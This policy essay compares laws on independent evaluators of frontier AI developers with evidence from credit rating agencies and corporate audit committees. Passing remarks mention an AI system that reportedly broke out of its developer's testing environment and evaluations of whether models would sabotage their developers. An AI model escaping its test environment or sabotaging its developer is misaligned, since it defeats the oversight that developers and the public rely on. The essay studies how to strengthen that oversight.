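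A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an IVO, a private evaluator licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's plan and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to judge how valuable its client's product is, which leaves a lot of room for unconscious bias.

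The annual audits would begin a year after the bill became law. The IVO assessments would begin a year after the department first licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on a client, so slow licensing could delay them indefinitely.

California's Secretary of State entered SB 813 into law on September 9 as Chapter 179, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues also list it as enacted in September. Weil wrote that the bill failed, but was describing an earlier version. That version would have given developers civil immunity for harm from models that a private organisation had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Legislators later removed the immunity. Under the final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

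SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for becoming an IVO, but it expressly does not require anyone to hire one. Starting January 1, 2029, its companion, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires AI auditors to register with the state before they sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

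Connecticut's pilot is voluntary too. It is part of a broad AI law enacted in May, which Kalkar and colleagues cite as HB 5222. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against standards the state sets. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in court, though Weil notes it isn't fully shielded from liability. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence.

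The EU's code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Unlike the Illinois audit, this requires testing the model itself. The code exempts models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, and developers that make a reasonable effort to find a qualified evaluator but fail.

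### Who hires and who pays

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor and may pay for its services, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The federal bill repeats these terms almost word for word for its annual audits. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but also bars contingent fees, and AB 1405 also allows reasonable pay. Weil expects companies would typically choose and pay their IVOs in Connecticut too.

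So legislators have mostly adopted the first of the four positions, that developers may pay under safeguards. Their fee rules closely resemble the first two rules in Apollo Research's policy, and neither set lowers *r*, the chance that an evaluator loses the client by reporting plainly.

None of these texts bars evaluators from taking developers' money, as METR's policy does, and none creates a pooled fund to pay them. Illinois may charge large developers fees to divide the cost of administering its Act among them. It could collect money for evaluators the same way, but it would need another law.

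The hiring clauses in Illinois, California and the federal bill don't mention a board committee either. A developer could let its safety committee or its chief executive choose the auditor. This could create a conflict of interest in Illinois, where the auditor must assess whether the developer has given suitable senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the Act, because those same staff might have hired the auditor. Legislators could prevent this by adding one sentence that copies the rule for audit committees.

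The federal bill's IVO system comes closest to taking the choice away from the company. The developer would still pick its IVO, but only from licensed firms, much as in the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system, could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding. The wording might let the Under Secretary assign this assessment to an IVO other than the one the developer hired. The provisions on IVOs don't specify who would pay for the extra assessment.

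### What independence means

Illinois and the federal bill forbid a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but they don't define the term. Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic selling Claude, could probably audit Anthropic if the term covers only shares and loans, but not if it covers any large commercial stake in the other company's success.

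Like the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, the rule lets a developer's rivals own stakes in its auditor, so Goodfire could audit OpenAI even if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire.

For conflicts among an auditor's staff, Illinois relies on disclosure. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them. AB 1405 goes further and forbids some of these conflicts:

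- An auditor may not take an audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This looks much harder for Accenture to satisfy at Anthropic.
- It may not review its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the developer.
- Its staff may not seek or negotiate a job with the developer while working on the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

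If these rules had applied to METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job there would have had to end the talks or leave the assessment. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version doesn't, so an auditor can start job talks the day after finishing and may judge the company less strictly in the hope of being hired. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

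SB 813 requires an IVO's operations and management to be independent of the company it assesses. But the working groups that advise the state on the state's criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' technical knowledge will be useful, but developers will also have a say in who is fit to evaluate them.

The federal bill sets the most demanding test. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and it would lose the licence if a later change compromised that independence. An evaluator that got all its income from developers seems unlikely to pass this test, yet the bill expects developers to hire IVOs. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Those rules could cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from developers,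 as FAR.AI caps its own, or simply require disclosure. The Under Secretary alone would therefore choose between the first position and something close to the second.

### Who gets the report

The Illinois auditor delivers its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, they are still entitled only to a redacted version. The developer must describe and justify what it removes, but the officials can't easily check whether a deleted paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. The developer can also bind the auditor to confidentiality.

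Under the federal bill, an IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so management could not negotiate over the text after seeing it. The Under Secretary could read the unredacted report and review any redaction that looked too broad. An IVO would have seven days to file a new report if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

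The bill also gives an IVO a reason to report problems. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had ignored it. Without a licence it would lose every client, including the one it had protected by staying silent. With the earlier figures (*r* of 0.5, and a 0.1 chance of exposure, *d*), an IVO would need six equally valuable clients for reporting to pay, compared with seven when only its reputation was at stake. If extra assessments doubled *d* to 0.2, three clients would be enough. This assumes that the IVO always loses its licence if exposed.

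However, the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But an IVO that was merely careless would risk little more than its licence and reputation.

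California's rules give the public less information, because neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires anyone to publish an assessment's findings. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year on their own methods and on funding changes that affect their independence. Signatories to the EU code report to the European Commission's AI Office and must explain why they chose their evaluator, which at least makes it harder to pick a weak one without giving a reason.

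### The drafters' reasons and the federal bill's prospects

The drafters explained why they wanted outside review but said little about why developers should choose the reviewer. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) that the two bills would create a system of independent, verified auditors with known standards.

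Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the federal bill. They want one national standard for audits, to prevent differing state rules, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and argued that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

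LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and, as of September, shows no action since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats, Trahan's party, won both houses in the November elections, so they will decide whether a new version gets a vote. President Trump could still veto it, and Levi and colleagues note that his administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers.

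A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, if that law's audit rules are at least substantially equivalent. Until the state designates such a law, the Illinois audit is the only one in the table that an American developer will have to undergo.

| Text | Who must be evaluated | Who chooses and pays | Test of independence | Who gets the report | Start |
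|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The developer | No financial interest either way; no contingent fee | The developer; the state and public get redacted copies | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Frontier developers above $50 million in revenue, with at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | The developer | Same as Illinois | The developer; the public gets a redacted copy, and the Under Secretary can see what was removed | One year after enactment |
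| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Frontier developers above $5 billion in revenue, with at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years | The developer chooses a licensed IVO and would presumably pay | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | The Under Secretary and developer together; the public gets a redacted copy | One year after the first suitable licence |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Typically the company, from up to five approved IVOs | State approval | A company that passes can use the result in court | Enacted May 2026 |
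| California SB 813 | Nobody | The company, if it wants an assessment | No dependence on or control by the company; no contingent fee | No rule for individual assessments | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | The company | No impairing relationships, self-review or job talks during the audit | The company | January 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks, with exceptions | The developer chooses and must give free access | "Independent" and "adequately qualified" | The AI Office | August 2025 |

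## Whether payment by the rated party biases credit ratings

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Companies that sell bonds have been able to do the same with credit rating agencies for about fifty years, so economists have had time to measure the effect on ratings.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's ratings run from AAA, the safest, to D, for debt already in default. Ratings of BBB− and above are called "investment grade", and anything lower is called "junk". Each step, such as from A− to A, is called a notch. Moody's and Fitch, the other two large agencies, use similar scales.

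A better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. It also brings in more buyers, because many pension funds can hold only investment-grade bonds. In September 2026, GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* relayed a report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying the agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once the two companies went public.

### Why agencies began charging borrowers

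For most of the twentieth century, rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. But investors who hadn't paid could get the ratings from those who had, and Financial History (2015) notes that cheap photocopying made this much easier. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, an agency can publish its ratings to everyone and still make money.

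Besides paying for ratings, issuers gave the agencies private information. In *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, Bush calls the switch to charging issuers crucial to the industry's survival but also the root cause of its conflicts of interest. By 2011, the issuer-pays model accounted for 99% of outstanding ratings from the agencies that US regulators recognise.

AI evaluation has the same problem with people reading reports without paying for them. If METR published its reports, few readers would pay, and if it sold them only to the people who rely on them, most of the public would never see them. So the money has to come from developers, donors or taxpayers.

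### S&P's ratings before and after 1974

For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, and then they rose to the same level. A general change in the economy should have moved both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P's caught up.

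S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is the pattern to expect if an agency is more lenient when it has more to lose.

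But S&P might have raised its ratings because it had learned more about the issuers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that once agencies charged issuers, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid agencies. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. Bonsall argues that agencies get better private information from issuers they have contracts with.

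Both studies could be right, since an agency can become more accurate overall while still favouring its most valuable clients. For AI, Bonsall's result supports the argument that developer fees can pay for a better search. But part of the benefit came from access, and METR has shown that an evaluator can sometimes get access without charging for its work.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

Jiang and colleagues measured a small bias, but the errors in ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) were much larger. A CDO is a pool of debts, often including bonds backed by mortgages, that a bank divides into layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one can be much safer than the whole pool. The bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on it.

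Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs using data from one of the three large rating agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA. In a 2009 draft with more detailed figures, they found that 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's result were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

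The agency raised the AAA share most for CDOs with the smallest share under the model, from 42.6% to 69.4% in the lowest fifth. It changed almost nothing in the fifth with the largest share. Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor extra protection such as insurance explained the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

The agency also required most AAA tranches issued before April 2007 to meet only its weaker AA standard. Accounting for both departures, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight notches lower.

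In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech counts more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities in 2007 and 2008. In November 2007 alone, 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches.

Griffin and Tang could show that the agency's judgement pushed ratings up, but not how much of this was due to fees, because they had no investor-paid agency to compare it with. According to them, regulators went through more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The scarcity of evidence of deliberate misconduct fits the theory that reviewers drift towards the client's view without noticing.

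Negotiations between banks and rating agencies left plenty of room for bias. Banks could run an agency's software free of charge, so they often knew the likely rating before asking for one. The two sides then discussed the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

### Picking the best of several honest opinions

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest, because an issuer can collect several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Skreta and Veldkamp model this in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*.

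Suppose three agencies each estimate a bond's quality. Their errors are independent, follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and average zero. The issuer publishes the highest estimate. The average error in what it publishes can be worked out in four steps:

1. The average gap between any two of the estimates is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations.
2. Three estimates form three pairs, so their gaps add up to 3.39 standard deviations on average.
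3. That total is always twice the distance between the highest estimate and the lowest, because the two smaller gaps together equal the largest. The highest and lowest are therefore 1.69 apart on average.
4. The errors are symmetric, so the highest estimate is on average half that distance above the truth, or about 0.85 standard deviations.

The published rating is too high seven times out of eight, although each agency on its own is too high only half the time.

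A developer could do the same with evaluators. If a model's true risk is one standard deviation above the limit in the developer's safety framework, an honest evaluator would mistakenly place it below the limit about 16% of the time. The developer's chance of getting at least one such report rises quickly as it asks more evaluators. The average errors for two, five and ten opinions come from the University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics*.

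| Independent opinions | Average error if only the best is published, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one clears the unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

A developer may not need several evaluators to select a favourable result. METR made three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, and a developer that controlled the report could publish only the most convenient one. Readers usually can't tell how many other results the developer left out.

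In practice, evaluators' errors are correlated because they use many of the same methods and tests. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias from choosing the best of three would be 0.42 standard deviations, half what it would be if the errors were independent. But the evaluators' agreement would be less reassuring, since they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Skreta and Veldkamp's model also suggests why ratings shopping might have become a problem only when securities grew complicated. Agencies give nearly identical ratings to a simple bond, so the issuer has little reason to withhold any of them. Once an asset is complex enough for honest agencies to disagree, the issuer benefits from choosing which ratings to publish. The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that frontier models are more than complex enough for honest evaluators to disagree.

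In an article for the economists' network CEPR, Skreta and Veldkamp warn that ratings can be biased either by pressure from fees or by shopping, in which issuers pick the most favorable rating, so fixing one problem is unlikely to be enough. Similarly, AI developers can still choose which evaluators' reports to cite even if the evaluators refuse their money.

There is some evidence that issuers shopped for ratings before the financial crisis. Benmelech found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This is consistent with issuers having discarded less favourable opinions, though such tranches may also have been riskier in other ways.

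### Whether more agencies help

Politicians and regulators long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* using the growth of Fitch, which was much faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

Ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher where Fitch had a larger market share. When Fitch's share rose by one standard deviation (14.2 percentage points), the ratings rose by 0.19 of a notch, which is about the same as rating one firm in five a notch higher.

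The ratings also predicted defaults less well where Fitch's share was high. In one test, firms with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that a good reputation is worth less to a rating agency when competitors will take some of its future profits anyway.

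The result is disputed. When Becker and Milbourn controlled for differences between firms, the effect on ratings shrank to about one firm in nine and became statistically weaker. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings.

Competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors, seems to have had a better effect. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, Xia (2014) studied how S&P's ratings of 588 firms between 1999 and 2011 changed when Egan-Jones began covering the same firms. According to CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014), S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to credit risk. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

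S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than its own. S&P was therefore not simply copying its new rival, and may have feared that Egan-Jones would expose its leniency. Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover, which makes it harder to tell whether its coverage caused S&P's response, but Xia tested the result in three further ways.

For AI, this suggests that adding a third or fourth developer-funded evaluator might achieve less than adding one funded by someone else. A donor-funded evaluator could improve the work of evaluators paid by developers without replacing them.

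### The defence of issuer-pays

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defended issuer-pays in *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020). Mandel looked at the worst part of the market, the mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P had rated in 2006, just before the crisis. Even there, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years.

A correct ranking of bonds helps an investor choosing between two of them. It is less useful to a pension fund that can buy only investment-grade debt, because every rating can be several notches too high while the order stays correct. Like the pension fund, an overseer deciding whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold has a question that a correct ranking can't answer, because it needs to know how dangerous the model is.

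Mandel's second argument is that investors have interests of their own. Before they buy a bond, they may prefer a low rating, which makes it cheaper. Once they own it, they would rather the agency didn't downgrade it. Egan-Jones provides some evidence for this:

- CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports at least three cases in which its founder and main analyst, Sean Egan, learned whether a client was betting on or against a company.
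- Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that the agency tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This would suit clients who wanted those yields but faced rules based on ratings.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with the three large agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. An agency's own standards evidently matter, as well as who pays it.

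Mandel also points out that most bond buyers want ratings from several agencies and demand a higher return when ratings look inflated. This limits what issuers gain by shopping for favorable ratings, but it works only because buyers can see how many agencies rated a bond. People who read a developer's system card can't see how many evaluations are behind it.

### Attempts to change who chooses

After the crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign a rating agency to each new structured product, such as a CDO. The issuer would still pay but could no longer pick which agency gave the first rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled US financial regulation, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea. The SEC then had to create an assignment system only if it judged one necessary or appropriate.

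The SEC reported in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered three options:

1. an assignment system;
2. changes to an existing programme that gives agencies the issuer hasn't hired access to information about a deal;
3. new ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy.

It recommended only a roundtable to discuss them. Because Congress had left the decision to the SEC, the proposal could lapse without anyone formally rejecting it. By 2020, two SEC advisory committees were again examining how rating agencies are paid, but Bush was still criticising the SEC's inaction in 2022.

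Opponents had serious objections. Mandel argues that an agency that is assigned work at random has little reason to do more than an average job. Rewarding accuracy would help, but regulators might need a whole credit cycle to learn which agencies had been accurate. Agencies might also give overly harsh ratings to avoid embarrassing downgrades later. And they rate government debt, so a government that controlled the list could pressure them.

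The European Union let issuers keep paying for ratings but restricted their choices. It requires two ratings for structured products and makes issuers change agencies periodically for some of these products. In the example with three honest agencies, if the issuer had to publish its two best ratings, the average error would be 0.42 standard deviations, half the error when it publishes only the best one.

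Users of ratings can protect themselves even better by deciding in advance how to combine them. Becker and Milbourn report that the Lehman bond index used the lower of the S&P and Moody's ratings to separate investment-grade bonds from junk. From July 2005 it used the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's. If all three agencies are honest, the middle rating is correct on average. A safety committee could adopt the same rule for evaluators, provided the developer had to register every evaluation before knowing the result.

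### The dispute over private credit

A newer argument concerns private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers outside the public bond markets. For many of these loans, American insurers rely on "private letter ratings", which usually only the issuer and selected investors can see. A higher rating lets the insurer hold less capital, so in this market an investor may want a generous rating as much as the borrower does.

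The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets standards for US insurance regulators, found that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than those from its own valuation office. The gap was 3 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Three notches are enough to lift a loan from the top junk rating to BBB+. These findings were reported in a Financial Times article, one of several that Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency, submitted to the EU's financial markets regulator.

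The NAIC also looked at 109 securities that moved from its own assessment to a private rating in 2023. About 80% received a higher rating and 4% received a lower one. These figures suggest that insurers were shopping for higher ratings, but they don't prove that the new ratings were wrong, since insurers had good reason to seek a second opinion when they thought the first was too harsh.

In May 2025, Fitch used the study to question the quality of smaller rivals' ratings. Kroll, one of those rivals, accused Fitch of relying on "statistically unsound" research to win business. By then the NAIC had withdrawn the study, saying it needed to clarify the analysis, but Fitch stood by its own report. In October, the Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, warned that commercial pressure on small agencies could have inflated private ratings.

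Egan-Jones, whose investor-paid ratings had made S&P more careful, was now among the agencies under suspicion. It had about 20 analysts and issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024, or about 180 per analyst. Egan-Jones replied that its analysts averaged more than 13 days on new deals, excluding some narrower work, and that defaults had been far lower than its ratings implied. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the SEC was raising questions about a rating agency behind the private credit boom.

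Secret ratings make it hard to settle whether payment by the rated party creates bias, because outsiders can't compare them. Outsiders also can't compare AI evaluations that go only to the developer, whoever paid for them.

### How far AI evaluators resemble rating agencies

In both credit rating and AI evaluation, the fees are small for the company under review, but the reviewer's dependence on them matters more. A large rating agency has so many corporate clients that it could lose almost any one of them without much harm, yet Jiang and colleagues still found lenient ratings where fees were likely to be high. A specialist AI evaluator has only a handful of possible clients, so it depends far more on each one.

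Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often. The agency may have become too friendly with these firms, or the firms may have learned how to influence its ratings. Leading AI developers release new models so often that an evaluator and a developer could build a close relationship within a year or two. The developer could also learn how to do well on the evaluator's tests without making its models any safer.

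A AAA rating is useful even to regulated investors who doubt it, because it lets them buy a bond or hold less capital against it. Favourable AI evaluations don't yet bring a comparable legal benefit. In California and Connecticut they may help a company defend itself in court, but that gives developers much less incentive to shop for a lenient evaluator. If a law let developers release a model or avoid liability simply by obtaining a favourable report, they would have a reason to buy reports that nobody believed.

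Egan-Jones could rate a public company from its published accounts without asking permission. An outsider can test an AI model in a similar way once the model is on sale, but needs the developer's consent to test it earlier. This makes it harder for a donor-funded evaluator to have the effect on AI evaluation that Egan-Jones had on S&P, at least before a model's release.

Some mistakes in AI evaluations come to light faster than bad credit ratings do. If an evaluator reports that a model can't perform a task, users may prove the evaluator wrong within days of the release. Mistakes about whether a model would sabotage its developer or help with a biological attack could stay hidden for years. Economists can check credit ratings against thousands of past defaults, yet only a financial crisis revealed how bad the CDO ratings were. AI evaluators have no comparable record, so nobody could yet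 repeat Becker and Milbourn's default test on them.

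## Whether audit committees made company auditors more independent

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice of auditor from the executives of listed US companies to audit committees, whereas reformers never managed to take the choice of rating agency away from bond issuers. Research on audit committees is the closest evidence on whether a board safety committee would make AI evaluators more independent.

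### Markets in a laboratory

Auditor independence is hard to measure at real companies because outsiders rarely learn whether an auditor that approved the accounts had noticed a problem and kept quiet. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) measured violations of independence directly by creating experimental markets and varying who could hire and fire the auditor. When investors had this power instead of managers, the proportion of violations fell significantly. Further analysis suggested that fewer violations also meant more economic value for the market as a whole.

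The experiment is good evidence that an auditor's honesty depends partly on who can fire it. But the investors in it were protecting their own interests, while directors on an audit committee act for other people and get much of their information from the managers whose accounts the auditor is checking. A safety committee's position would be even less like the experiment, since many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no stake in the company.

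Informal contact with management can also affect auditors' independence. *The Auditor Selection Process* (Vandennieuwenhuysen, 2024), a review of 91 studies, describes an experiment by Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) in which companies had to change auditors periodically. Auditors who could talk informally with managers put in less effort and were less sceptical of what the managers told them. Embedded evaluators talk to a developer's staff all the time, so the same could happen to them, whoever hired them.

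### Dismissal after a going-concern warning

An auditor that seriously doubts whether a company will survive must say so in its report. Managers dread these "going-concern" warnings, which can scare off lenders and so help cause the failure. These warnings are probably the closest equivalent in auditing to an AI evaluation that threatens a major launch. How often auditors lose clients after issuing them is some evidence about *r*, the chance that a reviewer loses its client for reporting plainly.

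In *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, Carcello and Neal (2003) studied new going-concern warnings that the six largest audit firms issued between 1988 and 1999. Audit committees protected the auditor from dismissal more effectively if they were more independent, knew more about corporate governance and owned less of the company's stock.

The result on stock strengthens the case for barring safety committee members from owning shares, because a report that delays a launch, like a going-concern warning, may immediately lower the share price.

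Counting dismissals misses some of the pressure on auditors, because an auditor that expects to lose the client over a warning may leave it out. In *Audit committee composition and auditor reporting* (2000), Carcello and Neal examined companies that were in financial distress in 1994. The larger the share of the audit committee made up of affiliated directors, who have ties to the company beyond their board seat, the less likely the auditor was to issue a warning. If auditors gave warnings only where they expected the committee to back them, dismissals would be rare even if the threat of dismissal kept many auditors quiet.

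Both studies compare different companies, so the committees may not have caused the difference. A company that appoints independent directors may also have managers who are less inclined to fire an auditor. The data also come from before 2002, when the law did not yet give committees the power to hire auditors.

Later data are less encouraging. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between the committee's accounting expertise and either the likelihood of a warning or the dismissal of auditors that gave one. The Act required every committee member to be independent, which may have made committees so similar that the remaining differences no longer mattered much. Or other parts of the Act may have made auditors more willing to give warnings, whatever the committee was like. Either way, the pattern from the 1990s can't show that the Act lowered *r*.

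### Who runs the selection

*How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) follows one company as it chose an auditor. The law gave the decision to the audit committee, but Vandennieuwenhuysen recounts that the vice-president for finance was the bidders' only point of contact and controlled the information they received. The committee's chair met every bidder, partly to tell them about the finance chief.

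All of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, bid for the work and tried to show special expertise, but neither management nor the committee could see much difference between them. The bidders therefore competed by showing how responsive they would be to management, for example by choosing teams that would suit the finance chief. The committee eventually delegated the decision to management. The company hired the cheapest bidder, although management and the committee had both said that cutting the fee was not their priority.

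An auditor that won a client by promising to get on with the finance chief is badly placed to challenge the accounts later. The same could easily happen at an AI developer. If the head of safety research wrote the request for bids, arranged the meetings and supplied the data, the safety committee could have sole legal power to choose the evaluator and still hire the one management wanted.

Interviews suggest that this company was not unusual. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright spoke to 30 managers and partners at three of the Big Four audit firms in 2006. The auditors said that audit committees had become far more active, expert and powerful. The committees met more than six times a year on average, up from two or three in 2000. Yet many of those interviewed still saw management as a major influence on auditor appointments and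 dismissals, and about half said that talking to the committee didn't help to resolve disputes with management.

The Act was only four years old at the time, so companies might have needed longer to change their habits. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes newer interviews with 21 Big Four partners, who had almost 27 years of experience on average. They too thought that management often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing, and said that auditors usually settled contentious questions with management before the committee heard about them. These are auditors' impressions, not records of who made each decision. But the impressions matter even if committees are stronger than auditors think, because auditors act on their own estimate of *r*.

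Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process* (2024) reports that at European companies the audit committee has authority over choosing the auditor but uses management to draft the request for bids and the criteria for judging them. Vandennieuwenhuysen studied eight large Dutch companies and found that they ran formal, well-documented selections but often based the decision on personal fit. They used scorecards more to make the process look orderly than to pick the auditor.

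This is partly because managers work with the auditor every day and the committee doesn't. A developer's engineers would likewise have to give an evaluator access, explain their systems and answer its questions. Ignoring their opinion of an evaluator's competence would be unwise, but the committee could have its own technical adviser write the selection criteria and could talk to bidders without management present.

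### Finance chiefs, fees and old colleagues

Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, used changes in audit fees to compare the influence of finance chiefs and audit committees. During the recession of 2008 and 2009, finance chiefs wanted to cut fees to save money. Audit committees had reason to resist, because companies in trouble are riskier to audit and need more work. A larger fee cut therefore suggests that the finance chief had more influence.

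The study covered 9,214 firm-years (one company's data for one year). Beck and Mauldin measured power mainly by tenure. They ranked finance chiefs by their years at the company and committees by their members' years on the board, then divided each ranking into quarters. Audit fees fell by 4% on average. According to Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees*, the cuts disappeared where the committee ranked two quarters higher than the finance chief, and doubled where the finance chief ranked two quarters higher.

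All of these committees had the same legal authority over fees, but their influence evidently varied widely. Length of service may partly reflect other differences between companies, although other measures of power gave similar results. Mauldin doubted that further legislation would help, because old habits had persisted even though the law was clear.

A new safety committee would start near the bottom of such a ranking. Single fixed terms would make its members less dependent on management, but if those terms were short, the members would always be less experienced than the executives. Long terms that end in different years would avoid this.

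Outsiders can rarely see how a committee reached its decision. Liu, Lobo and Yu note in *Is Audit Committee Equity Compensation Related to Audit Fees?* that in 2015 the SEC called for committees to disclose how they set the auditor's pay. A safety committee could publish who drafted the selection criteria, which evaluators bid and whether management recommended the winner.

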